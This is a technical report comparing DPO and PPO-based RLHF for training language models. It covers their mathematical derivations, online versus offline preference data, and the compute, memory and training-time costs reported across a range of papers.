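# DPO and PPO-based RLHF compared: computational cost, online and offline data, and engineering burden

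## One objective, two training procedures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the internet, but this does not make it good at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this training uses comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. For several years the usual tool for the final step was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) then proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. The two procedures have the same goal in theory, but in practice they need different models in memory, different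 data and different amounts of engineering.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward model

In this literature the language model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

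The usual pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers $y$ to prompts $x$, and developers train the model $\pi_\theta$ to make those answers more probable by minimising the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

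The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "wins" and "loses"). To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses to one prompt. Each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A comparison is therefore noisy evidence about quality, and a model of it has to output the probability that one response is preferred over the other.

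The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula has long been used to study human choice. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, it follows if a person perceives each option's true score plus an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and picks the option with the higher total. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding the same number to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the probabilities, which is important later in this report.

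Nobody observes the scores, so developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a copy of the SFT model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. They choose its weights $\phi$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

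over the dataset of pairs $\mathcal{D}$. This is ordinary binary classification. The loss leaves the zero point of the scores open, so Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted them until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

### The shared objective

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy to score as high as possible. The trouble is that a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training, and a policy that maximises its score without restraint will wander off that territory or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Both procedures therefore start from a compromise:

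$$\max_{\theta}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model this training starts from, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

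Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize this expression because the expectation is over responses sampled from the policy, and gradients cannot pass through the sampling of discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning works around this by sampling responses from the policy, computing their rewards, and raising the probability of those with high reward.

### One iteration of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. One iteration of PPO on a language model works as follows.

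1. Sample. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. These sampled responses are the rollouts, and the program stores the probability that the policy gave to each token at the time.
2. Score. The reward model gives each finished response one number, which counts as a reward at the last token. The reference model runs over the same text, and every token incurs a penalty of $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's log-probability and the reference model's.
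3. Estimate advantages. A second trained network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage $\hat A_t$ is how much better the token turned out than this prediction.
4. Update. The optimiser takes one or more gradient steps on the policy, using the clipped loss below, and also trains the value model on the returns that the rollouts produced. The batch then goes in the bin and the updated policy writes the next one.

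The prompts need no labels at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 of them. The loss in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. At the first gradient step $\rho_t$ equals 1 everywhere. Suppose a token had a positive advantage. The optimiser raises its probability, and once that probability is more than 20% above its value at sampling time, the clipped term takes over, the loss goes flat and the token stops contributing a gradient. For a token with a negative advantage the same thing happens 20% below. The minimum makes the arrangement lopsided on purpose: if a good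 token's probability has somehow fallen by 30%, the unclipped term applies and the gradient pulls it back up.

The clip is there because the rollouts come from the old policy and become outdated as the policy changes, and several large steps on one batch can wreck the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no clip or penalty. The second average is negative because training went disastrously on one task. The clip is a soft limit. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to move further but bounds neither the ratio nor the KL divergence.

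The denominator of $\rho_t$ should be $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that produced the sample, as it is in both Schulman and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), one of the main comparisons of the two methods, instead has the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ there, in both the plain and clipped formulas. The arithmetic only makes sense with $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, because with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a good token would stop contributing a gradient for the rest of the run as soon as its probability was 20% above the starting model's. PPO-based RLHF uses both policies, which are identical only in the first batch. $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is updated at every iteration and appears in the ratio, while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays fixed and appears in the KL penalty.

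### Deriving DPO

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the shared objective and takes four steps. First, hold the reward function fixed and let $\pi$ be any probability distribution over responses whatsoever. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

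The denominator is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. It does not sum to 1, so divide it by its total, the partition function $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, and subtract $\log Z(x)$ to compensate. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised distribution, minus a term that does not involve $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is

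$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward 1 higher than the other, the optimal policy favours that answer by 73 to 27 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta=0.1$.

This formula was known before DPO, but it is of little use on its own because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

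The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward expresses it in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Third, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, once for the chosen response and once for the rejected one. Fourth, subtract. The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap. It cancels. The probability of a human preference now contains nothing except the optimal policy and the reference model. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

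$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average runs over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this substitution. The loss is computed from log-probabilities of text that already exists, so it can be differentiated directly and the sampling problem does not arise. A version for full rankings of several responses also exists, but Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as far less used in practice.

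### What the DPO gradient does

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A descent step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. As the policy comes to favour the chosen response more than it did at the start, the pair's weight shrinks toward zero. A pair that the policy orders wrongly gets a weight near 1.

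Without this weight, training can keep lowering the probability of the rejected response indefinitely, which destroys the model's language. Rafailov and colleagues trained an unweighted baseline that raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and on the summarisation task it produced strings of the word "when".

The loss constrains only the margin between the two responses. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert warns that the margin can widen while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. He shows a training run of a one-billion-parameter model in which the chosen response's log-probability drifts downward.

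### When the two procedures share an optimum

DPO provably solves the same problem as PPO-based RLHF if three conditions hold. Human preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model (or its extension to rankings) for some reward function, the reference model must give every response a probability above zero, and $\beta$ must be positive. The last two are easy to meet, since a language model's output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Given these two, Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as $\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ loses no generality, because any reward function can be put in that form, in exactly one way, by adding a constant for each prompt.

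The first step of the derivation makes a stronger assumption, that $\pi$ can be any distribution. Zeng and colleagues state this explicitly when they describe the closed form as the solution over all policies. A transformer with a fixed number of weights can represent only some distributions. If $\pi^*$ is not among them, the nearest distribution it can represent by the measure PPO optimises may not be the nearest by the measure DPO optimises. Both procedures must also reach the minimum of their losses, including the reward model's.

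Where these conditions hold, the two methods have the same optimal policy, but they can still differ in how many models a run keeps in memory, how long it takes and how often it fails. The theorem is also of limited help with a finite set of pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which A beat B. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy that puts 10% on A, 0.1% on B and 89.9% on C lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.49, even though nobody judged C and the preferred answer has become less likely. The pair does not determine the reward that a separate reward model would give C either. But during PPO such a policy would write C constantly, the reward model would score it, well or badly, and the KL penalty would grow as the policy moved away from the reference model. DPO does not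 sample or score C during training, so what happens to C depends on how the network generalises from A and B.

### Online, offline and on-policy

Online data are responses that the policy generates during training, typically the rollouts in a PPO run. Offline data are responses collected and labelled before training begins, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO. It contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from an unidentified large language model and a label marking the preferred one. Ivison and colleagues therefore classify PPO as online and DPO as offline.

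On-policy is a stricter term than online. A response is on-policy if the policy generated it with its current weights. When PPO takes a single gradient step on a fresh batch, that step is fully on-policy. In one experiment, Ivison and colleagues sampled responses to 512 prompts at once and then trained on them 64 at a time. The weights had already changed by the second group of 64, so the remaining responses were online but slightly off-policy.

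Offline data can also start out on-policy. For a task on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2-large, had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and built six preference pairs from each set of four. DPO then started from this same model, so the data matched the policy exactly at the first step. After that, training changed the policy while the 150,000 pairs stayed fixed, and the data were no longer on-policy.

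The DPO paper recommends this recipe, with both responses sampled from the reference model and then labelled. Its other two experiments departed from it because most people would rather reuse a public dataset than pay for new labels. The summarisation pairs came from a different, similarly trained model, and the dialogue pairs came from an unknown model. For the dialogue data, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on the chosen responses alone and used the result as the reference model, to narrow the gap between the dataset's text and what the model would write itself.

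### The claims of the 2023 paper

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as stable and computationally light, with no need for sampling during fine-tuning or significant hyperparameter tuning. The lack of sampling follows from the loss and is not really in dispute, although a model still had to generate the response pairs beforehand. The claim about tuning is empirical. They used $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ by default. For summarisation they raised $\beta$ to 0.5 and reported making no serious effort to tune it.

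They also claimed that the simpler method did not sacrifice quality. On film-review sentiment, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. In summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The dialogue experiment lacked a useful PPO baseline, because the public PPO model they tried did not beat Pythia-2.8B, the untuned model they had started from for DPO, at any prompt or sampling temperature. They instead used a stand-in for PPO, which sampled 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and DPO roughly matched it.

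The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left much larger ones to future work. They also left open how well a DPO-trained policy performs on prompts unlike those in its dataset, which they had examined in only one early test.

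## Model passes, memory and training time

DPO and PPO can require about the same amount of computation, but PPO needs about twice as much memory. The gap in training time is often wider still, because PPO has to generate text during training, which GPUs do slowly.

### Counting the passes

A convenient unit of computation is $F$, the number of operations in one forward pass over one sequence (a prompt and its response). A transformer's forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so for a model with 7 billion parameters and a sequence of 1,024 tokens, $F$ is about 14 trillion operations. A backward pass takes about $2F$ because it computes gradients for both the weights and the activations (the intermediate results inside each layer), and each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A training step on one sequence therefore takes about $3F$.

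For each preference pair, DPO runs the policy forward and backward over both responses, which takes $6F$, where $F$ is the compute for one forward pass over one response. It also runs the reference model forward over both, which takes $2F$, for a total of $8F$. Because the pairs and the reference model stay fixed, a program can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store two numbers per pair and remove the reference model from memory. Each training pass over a pair then takes $6F$.

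PPO handles one response at a time and runs more models over it:

| Step for one PPO rollout | Cost |
|---|---|
| The policy samples the response | $F$ |
| The policy recomputes the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens | $F$ |
| The reference model runs over the text | $F$ |
| The reward model scores it | $F$ |
| The value model runs over it | $F$ |
| Policy and value model each take a training step, per update epoch | $6F$ |

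Sampling requires only $F$ because of the key-value cache. To generate the 300th token, a transformer uses intermediate results, called keys and values, from the 299 tokens before it. If the program stores them, each token passes through the network only once, as in an ordinary forward pass. Without the cache, the model would process the whole text again for every new token.

The pass in the second row recomputes probabilities that the policy already computed while sampling. Many systems run it because their sampling software rounds numbers differently from their training software, and PPO's ratio is sensitive to the mismatch. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) leaves this pass out of its count.

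A rollout thus requires $11F$ of computation with one update epoch and $29F$ with four. DPO requires $4F$ per sequence, so PPO does roughly three to seven times as much arithmetic for each response it trains on.

Many recent measurements concern Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online method that drops the value model and instead compares several rollouts of the same prompt. Without the value model's forward pass and training step, a rollout takes $7F$. But GRPO needs more than one rollout per prompt, and with eight, a prompt takes $56F$, compared with $11F$ for PPO with one rollout.

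In these counts, all models are assumed to be the same size, all sequences the same length, and the compute per token constant. The last assumption is fine for chat answers but poor for very long ones. In the formula that Besta and colleagues use, attention over earlier tokens makes up about 2% of a layer's arithmetic at 1,024 tokens for a typical 7-billion-parameter model, but about 40% at 32,000.

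### The arithmetic of a whole run

DPO clearly takes less compute per response. But the total compute also depends on the reward model, which a PPO project has to train at $6F$ per pair, and on the number of passes DPO makes over its pairs, which is usually more than one. The main experiments by Ivison and colleagues are a good example because both methods used the same 60,908 examples and mostly the same size of model, 13 billion parameters. They trained DPO for three passes over the pairs and the reward model for one. PPO then made one pass over the prompts, with one rollout per prompt and one update epoch per batch.

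| Arithmetic per example | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | none | $6F$ |
| Policy training | $3\times 8F=24F$ | $11F$ |
| Total | $24F$ | $17F$ |
| Total with stored reference log-probabilities | $20F$ | not possible |

By this count, PPO did less arithmetic than DPO. Ivison and colleagues nevertheless write that PPO has a significantly higher computational cost, though they note that they didn't measure it. They are very probably right about GPU time, since one of their PPO runs took 60 hours.

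The result is easily reversed. Four update epochs per batch would raise PPO's total to $35F$, and a larger reward model would also raise it. The best policy in that paper was trained against a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Training a reward model of that size takes about $32F$ per pair before PPO begins, where $F$ is one forward pass of the 13-billion-parameter model. Even so, DPO needs more than a tenth of PPO's arithmetic, and its large savings are elsewhere.

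### Memory

The usual way to train a network takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages in the Adam optimiser. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes each. For models of 7 billion parameters this gives:

| Memory in GB | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 112 | 112 |
| Value model (trained) | none | 112 |
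| Reference model (frozen) | 14 | 14 |
| Reward model (frozen) | none | 14 |
| Total | 126 | 252 |

The value model accounts for almost all of the difference in memory between PPO and DPO. The next section explains why PPO needs one. NVIDIA's H100, a standard data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so DPO needs at least two of them and PPO at least four, with software splitting the models across the cards. Storing the reference log-probabilities reduces DPO's requirement from 126 GB to 112 GB. GRPO needs 140 GB with a reward model, or 126 GB if a program checks answers instead.

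None of these figures includes activations or the key-value cache, which can be larger than everything in the table. Training has to hold the activations of every layer until the backward pass uses them, while a frozen model can overwrite one layer's results with the next. *Gradient checkpointing* saves memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them later, which adds about one extra $F$ per training sequence. For a GRPO run on a model with about 7 billion parameters, *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a peak of 88.9 GiB on each of eight GPUs. The total is more than 700 GiB, of which the models' weights and optimiser state should take well under a quarter. *AAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO used 52.2 GiB per GPU for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 78.7 GiB for a 7-billion-parameter one. Memory rose by only about half for almost five times the parameters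 because the smaller model wrote much longer responses.

Three techniques change the picture, and academic groups rely on all of them.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. A typical set for a 7-billion-parameter model has 40 million parameters, which take 0.64 GB in training, compared with 112 GB for training all the weights. The reference model takes no extra memory for weights, because it is the same network with the adapters switched off. DPO then needs about 15 GB. PPO needs about 29 GB if its value model is a second set of adapters on the same weights. If the reward model is also a set of adapters on those weights, PPO needs under 16 GB, which nearly eliminates the twofold gap with DPO. LoRA saves less time than memory because it removes most of the weight gradients, which are about half of the backward pass, but still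 requires every forward pass.

Sharing a backbone means giving the policy an extra output layer that predicts the value, instead of running a separate value model. *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up PPO, trains its models this way. Sharing reduces memory from 252 to about 140 GB. It also reduces the arithmetic from $11F$ to about $7F$ per rollout, because one pass produces both the log-probabilities and the values. However, the policy and value losses both update the same weights, which may not end up suiting either objective.

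Offloading moves a model to the computer's main memory when it is not in use. Besta and colleagues point out that the frozen models are easy to offload because they have no gradients or optimiser state, and that a developer can also compress them or run them on separate machines. Moving 14 GB over a link of 50 GB per second takes about 0.3 seconds, which is tolerable once per batch.

Offloading also makes published memory figures hard to compare. In *OR Else* (2026), small PPO pipelines used 5.5 to 6 GB and GRPO pipelines about 4 GB. The paper attributes the difference to the GRPO code, which moved most of the reward model to ordinary memory and cut responses off at 64 tokens. It warns against reading the difference as an advantage of GRPO, which has no value model.

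### Why sampling takes longer than its arithmetic

Sampling accounts for one $F$ out of eleven in the pass count, but it took more than 95% of the training time in the PPO runs by Ivison and colleagues.

A forward pass over a finished text processes all its tokens at once, so the GPU can read the weights from memory and apply them to a thousand tokens together. Text generation is sequential, because the model can't compute token 300 until it has generated token 299. Each step produces only one token per response and requires the GPU to read all the weights again.

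Take a 7-billion-parameter model, whose weights fill 14 GB, on an H100, which reads 3.35 TB per second from its memory. One step takes at least

$$\frac{14\ \text{GB}}{3350\ \text{GB/s}}\approx 4.2\ \text{ms}$$

and a response of 512 tokens takes about 2.1 seconds. The arithmetic for one token would take the same GPU about 0.014 milliseconds at its nominal speed of roughly 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A forward pass over the finished text, with a prompt of another 512 tokens, could take as little as 15 milliseconds.

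Generating many responses at once reduces the time per response. If the GPU generates 64 together, they share each reading of the weights, and the 2.1 seconds work out to 33 milliseconds per response. With about 300, arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights, so the reading would no longer slow generation down.

The key-value cache prevents this. With ordinary attention, a model of this size stores about 0.5 MB per token, so a response and its prompt fill about 0.54 GB by the end. An 80 GB card that also holds the weights has room for roughly 120 such responses, far short of 300. The GPU must also read each response's cache at every step, and batching doesn't reduce this reading because responses can share only the cache for a common prompt. For 64 responses at their average length, the caches come to 26 GB, nearly twice the size of the weights. A step then takes about 12 milliseconds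 instead of 4, and the time per response, averaged over the batch, is about 95 milliseconds instead of 33. Newer models shrink the cache, often to a quarter or less, by letting several attention heads use the same keys and values.

Responses of uneven length waste more GPU capacity. Suppose 63 of the 64 responses end after 256 tokens and one runs to 1,024. The GPU has to run 1,024 steps, and 63 of the 64 places are empty for the last 768. Software can fill an empty place with a new prompt, but only while the training batch still has prompts waiting.

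The share of time spent on sampling therefore depends on how well a system batches it. On the figures above, the other ten passes of a PPO rollout take at least 145 milliseconds at nominal speed. Sampling accounts for 40% of the total if it takes 95 milliseconds, and 94% if the system generates one response at a time.

Ivison and colleagues in effect tested this when they sampled responses to 512 prompts at once instead of their usual 64. The run took 12 hours instead of 60, with the same number of responses and gradient steps. With two responses per prompt it took 16 hours, so doubling the responses added only a third to the time. The average score across their benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 61.1 in both faster runs, and they kept the slower setting for the rest of the paper.

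Generation time depends on the number of tokens produced in sequence, so long responses can add more training time than a larger model does. In *AAPO*, a GRPO step took 567 seconds with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose responses averaged about 3,000 tokens, and 299 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter model, whose responses averaged about 700. These runs used a plain generation routine, and according to the paper, a dedicated inference engine should cut the time considerably. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO runs on 64 H100s took 61 hours for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model, about 50% longer for eleven times the parameters. Doubling the number of rollouts nearly doubled the training time.

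### Work, depth and memory

Besta and colleagues, a group at ETH Zurich, express all this in the standard terms of parallel computing. *Work* is the total number of operations. *Depth* is the longest chain of operations that have to happen one after another, and no number of GPUs can bring the running time below it. They split a training iteration into generation, assessment (running the other models over the text) and training. For responses of $T$ tokens, their analysis comes to this:

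| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, generation | sampling every rollout | sampling every rollout | none in the loop |
| Work, assessment | forward passes of reference, reward and value models | forward passes of reference and reward models | forward passes of reference model and policy |
| Work, training | forward and backward, policy and value model | forward and backward, policy | forward and backward, policy |
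| Depth, generation | $T$ forward passes in a row | $T$ forward passes in a row | none in the loop |
| Depth, assessment | slowest of three forward passes | slower of two forward passes | slower of two forward passes |
| Depth, training | slower of two updates | one update | one update |
| Memory, generation | policy and key-value caches | policy and key-value caches | none in the loop |
| Memory, assessment | three models and small buffers | two models and small buffers | policy, reference model and activations |
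| Memory, training | policy, value model and activations | policy and activations | policy and activations |

For the same number of rollouts, PPO and GRPO differ only in the value model, which GRPO lacks. DPO differs more fundamentally because it has no chain of $T$ steps. Its inner loop is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with a second response and a reference model added. The table lists DPO's policy forward pass under both assessment and training, but the formula in the paper's summary counts it once, consistent with the $4F$ per sequence above. The depths for assessment assume that each model has its own GPUs. If the models take turns on the same GPUs, their times add up.

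Besta and colleagues add the caveat that a chain of $T$ steps doesn't mean generation must take up most of an iteration. The chain limits each response separately, so finished responses can go on to the reward and reference models while longer ones are still being generated, though this uses some memory. The paper isn't wholly consistent, since it also describes online methods as dominated by rollout generation, but measurements support the caveat.

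In *SetGRPO* (2026), an ordinary GRPO step took 82 seconds, including 48 for sampling (a little under 60%) and 18 for grading. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) used GRPO on four GPUs to train a model to write formal mathematical proofs. Sampling and checking 512 attempts took about 120 seconds per batch, and the update took about 70 seconds with one epoch, 140 with two and 210 with three. Sampling and checking therefore took 63% of the step with one epoch and 36% with three. The 95% in the PPO runs by Ivison and colleagues applies to their system at a batch of 64 and shouldn't be assumed for other systems.

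### Measured times

The widest measured gap is in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023). Training 8-billion-parameter models on 100,000 samples took 730 GPU-hours with PPO and 65 with the best offline method, on A100s, the generation of GPU before the H100. None of the offline methods was DPO. The best one, conditional alignment, writes each response's reward score into the prompt and then does ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so that a user can later ask for a high score. Another weights each sample by its score (64 GPU-hours), and a third discards low-scoring samples (27.5). The offline figures include generating and scoring the responses.

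The PPO figure is hard to generalise. The run used twelve machines with eight GPUs each: eight machines for the policy, two for the value model and one for each frozen model. The parts depended on one another's output, so machines stood idle. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had barely optimised the system. Their only speed-up for generation was kernel fusion, which combines small GPU operations into larger ones. The pass count gives PPO $11F$ per sample and conditional alignment about $4F$ for scoring and training, or $5F$ with generation, so the number of passes explains a factor of two or three, but the measured factor was 11. Slow decoding and idle machines presumably account for the rest, and both depend on the software.

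More recent papers have timed several methods on the same type of GPU. *EPO* (2025) used PPO and GRPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to act in two text-based simulations, SciWorld and ALFWorld. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) timed online methods on a dataset of helpful dialogue. These included RLOO, which like GRPO has no value model, and iterative supervised fine-tuning, which also trains on new samples but has a simpler loss. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) used LoRA to train models for information extraction, with three epochs each of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

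| Paper | Unit | PPO | GRPO | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EPO*, SciWorld | hours on eight H100s | 23 | 16 | |
| *EPO*, ALFWorld | hours on eight H100s | 23 | 18 | |
| *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* | minutes per batch on two GPUs | 14.10 | 12.85 | RLOO 12.69; iterative supervised fine-tuning 11.79 |
| *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | H100 GPU-hours | | 160–320 | DPO 32.6; supervised fine-tuning 11.0 |

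The last row comes closest to testing DPO's advantage directly, and in it GRPO used five to ten times as much GPU time as DPO. The range is wide because GRPO ran for about 80 hours on average, on two to four GPUs depending on the task. All the times in that row are estimates from observed runs, and the two methods used different software. DPO took three times as long as supervised fine-tuning, close to the predicted ratio of $8F/3F \approx 2.7$.

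Removing the value model saved between 9% and 30% of the time in the other rows. For the simulations in *EPO*, with the same number of rollouts and no reward model to run, the arithmetic alone would suggest a saving of 40%, but sampling and the simulations themselves take time under either method and reduce the saving. In the dialogue experiment, iterative supervised fine-tuning still took 84% as long as PPO, despite having no value model and about the simplest loss available, so most of an online method's training time there comes from working online. PPO isn't always slower than methods without a value model. In *OR Else*, it finished sooner than GRPO, though the paper doesn't claim that other implementations would rank them the same way.

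None of these papers timed DPO directly against PPO. Multiplying their ratios would put PPO's training time at roughly five to fifteen times DPO's, but the tasks, models and software differ, so this is only a guess at the order of magnitude. Other published comparisons are less reliable. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) lists 150 minutes for DPO and 106 for PPO, but DPO ran on an A40 and PPO on an A100, a much faster card. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, put the training cost at 1.5 times that of supervised fine-tuning for DPO and four to eight times for PPO. They offer no measurement or derivation, and their DPO figure is half of what *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* found.

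A university group with a good cluster can do an online run on a model of about 7 billion parameters. The PPO runs in *EPO* took 184 H100-hours each. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* estimates 152 GPU-hours for its GRPO run, on the newer H200. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), an alignment paper that used PPO as a tool, needed 24 to 48 hours on four H100s per run, or 96 to 192 GPU-hours, with the policy's weights compressed to 4 bits. That figure doesn't include the paper's search over learning rates, batch sizes and response lengths.

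The difference is far larger for a major open model. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's model family, reports that a sweep of DPO learning rates on its 32-billion-parameter model took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job. A single run needed at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The reinforcement-learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems. After the release, the developers continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which used about 113,000 GPU-hours. These runs were not PPO-based RLHF, and the 21-day extension was optional. DPO on a fixed dataset has much less use for that much compute.

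### The cost of making the pairs

Comparisons of DPO and PPO per training step leave out the sampling and labelling of DPO's preference pairs. UltraFeedback, the dataset on which both methods did best in experiments by Ivison and colleagues, contains responses from 17 language models and preference labels from GPT-4. Researchers who download it don't have to generate or label the responses themselves.

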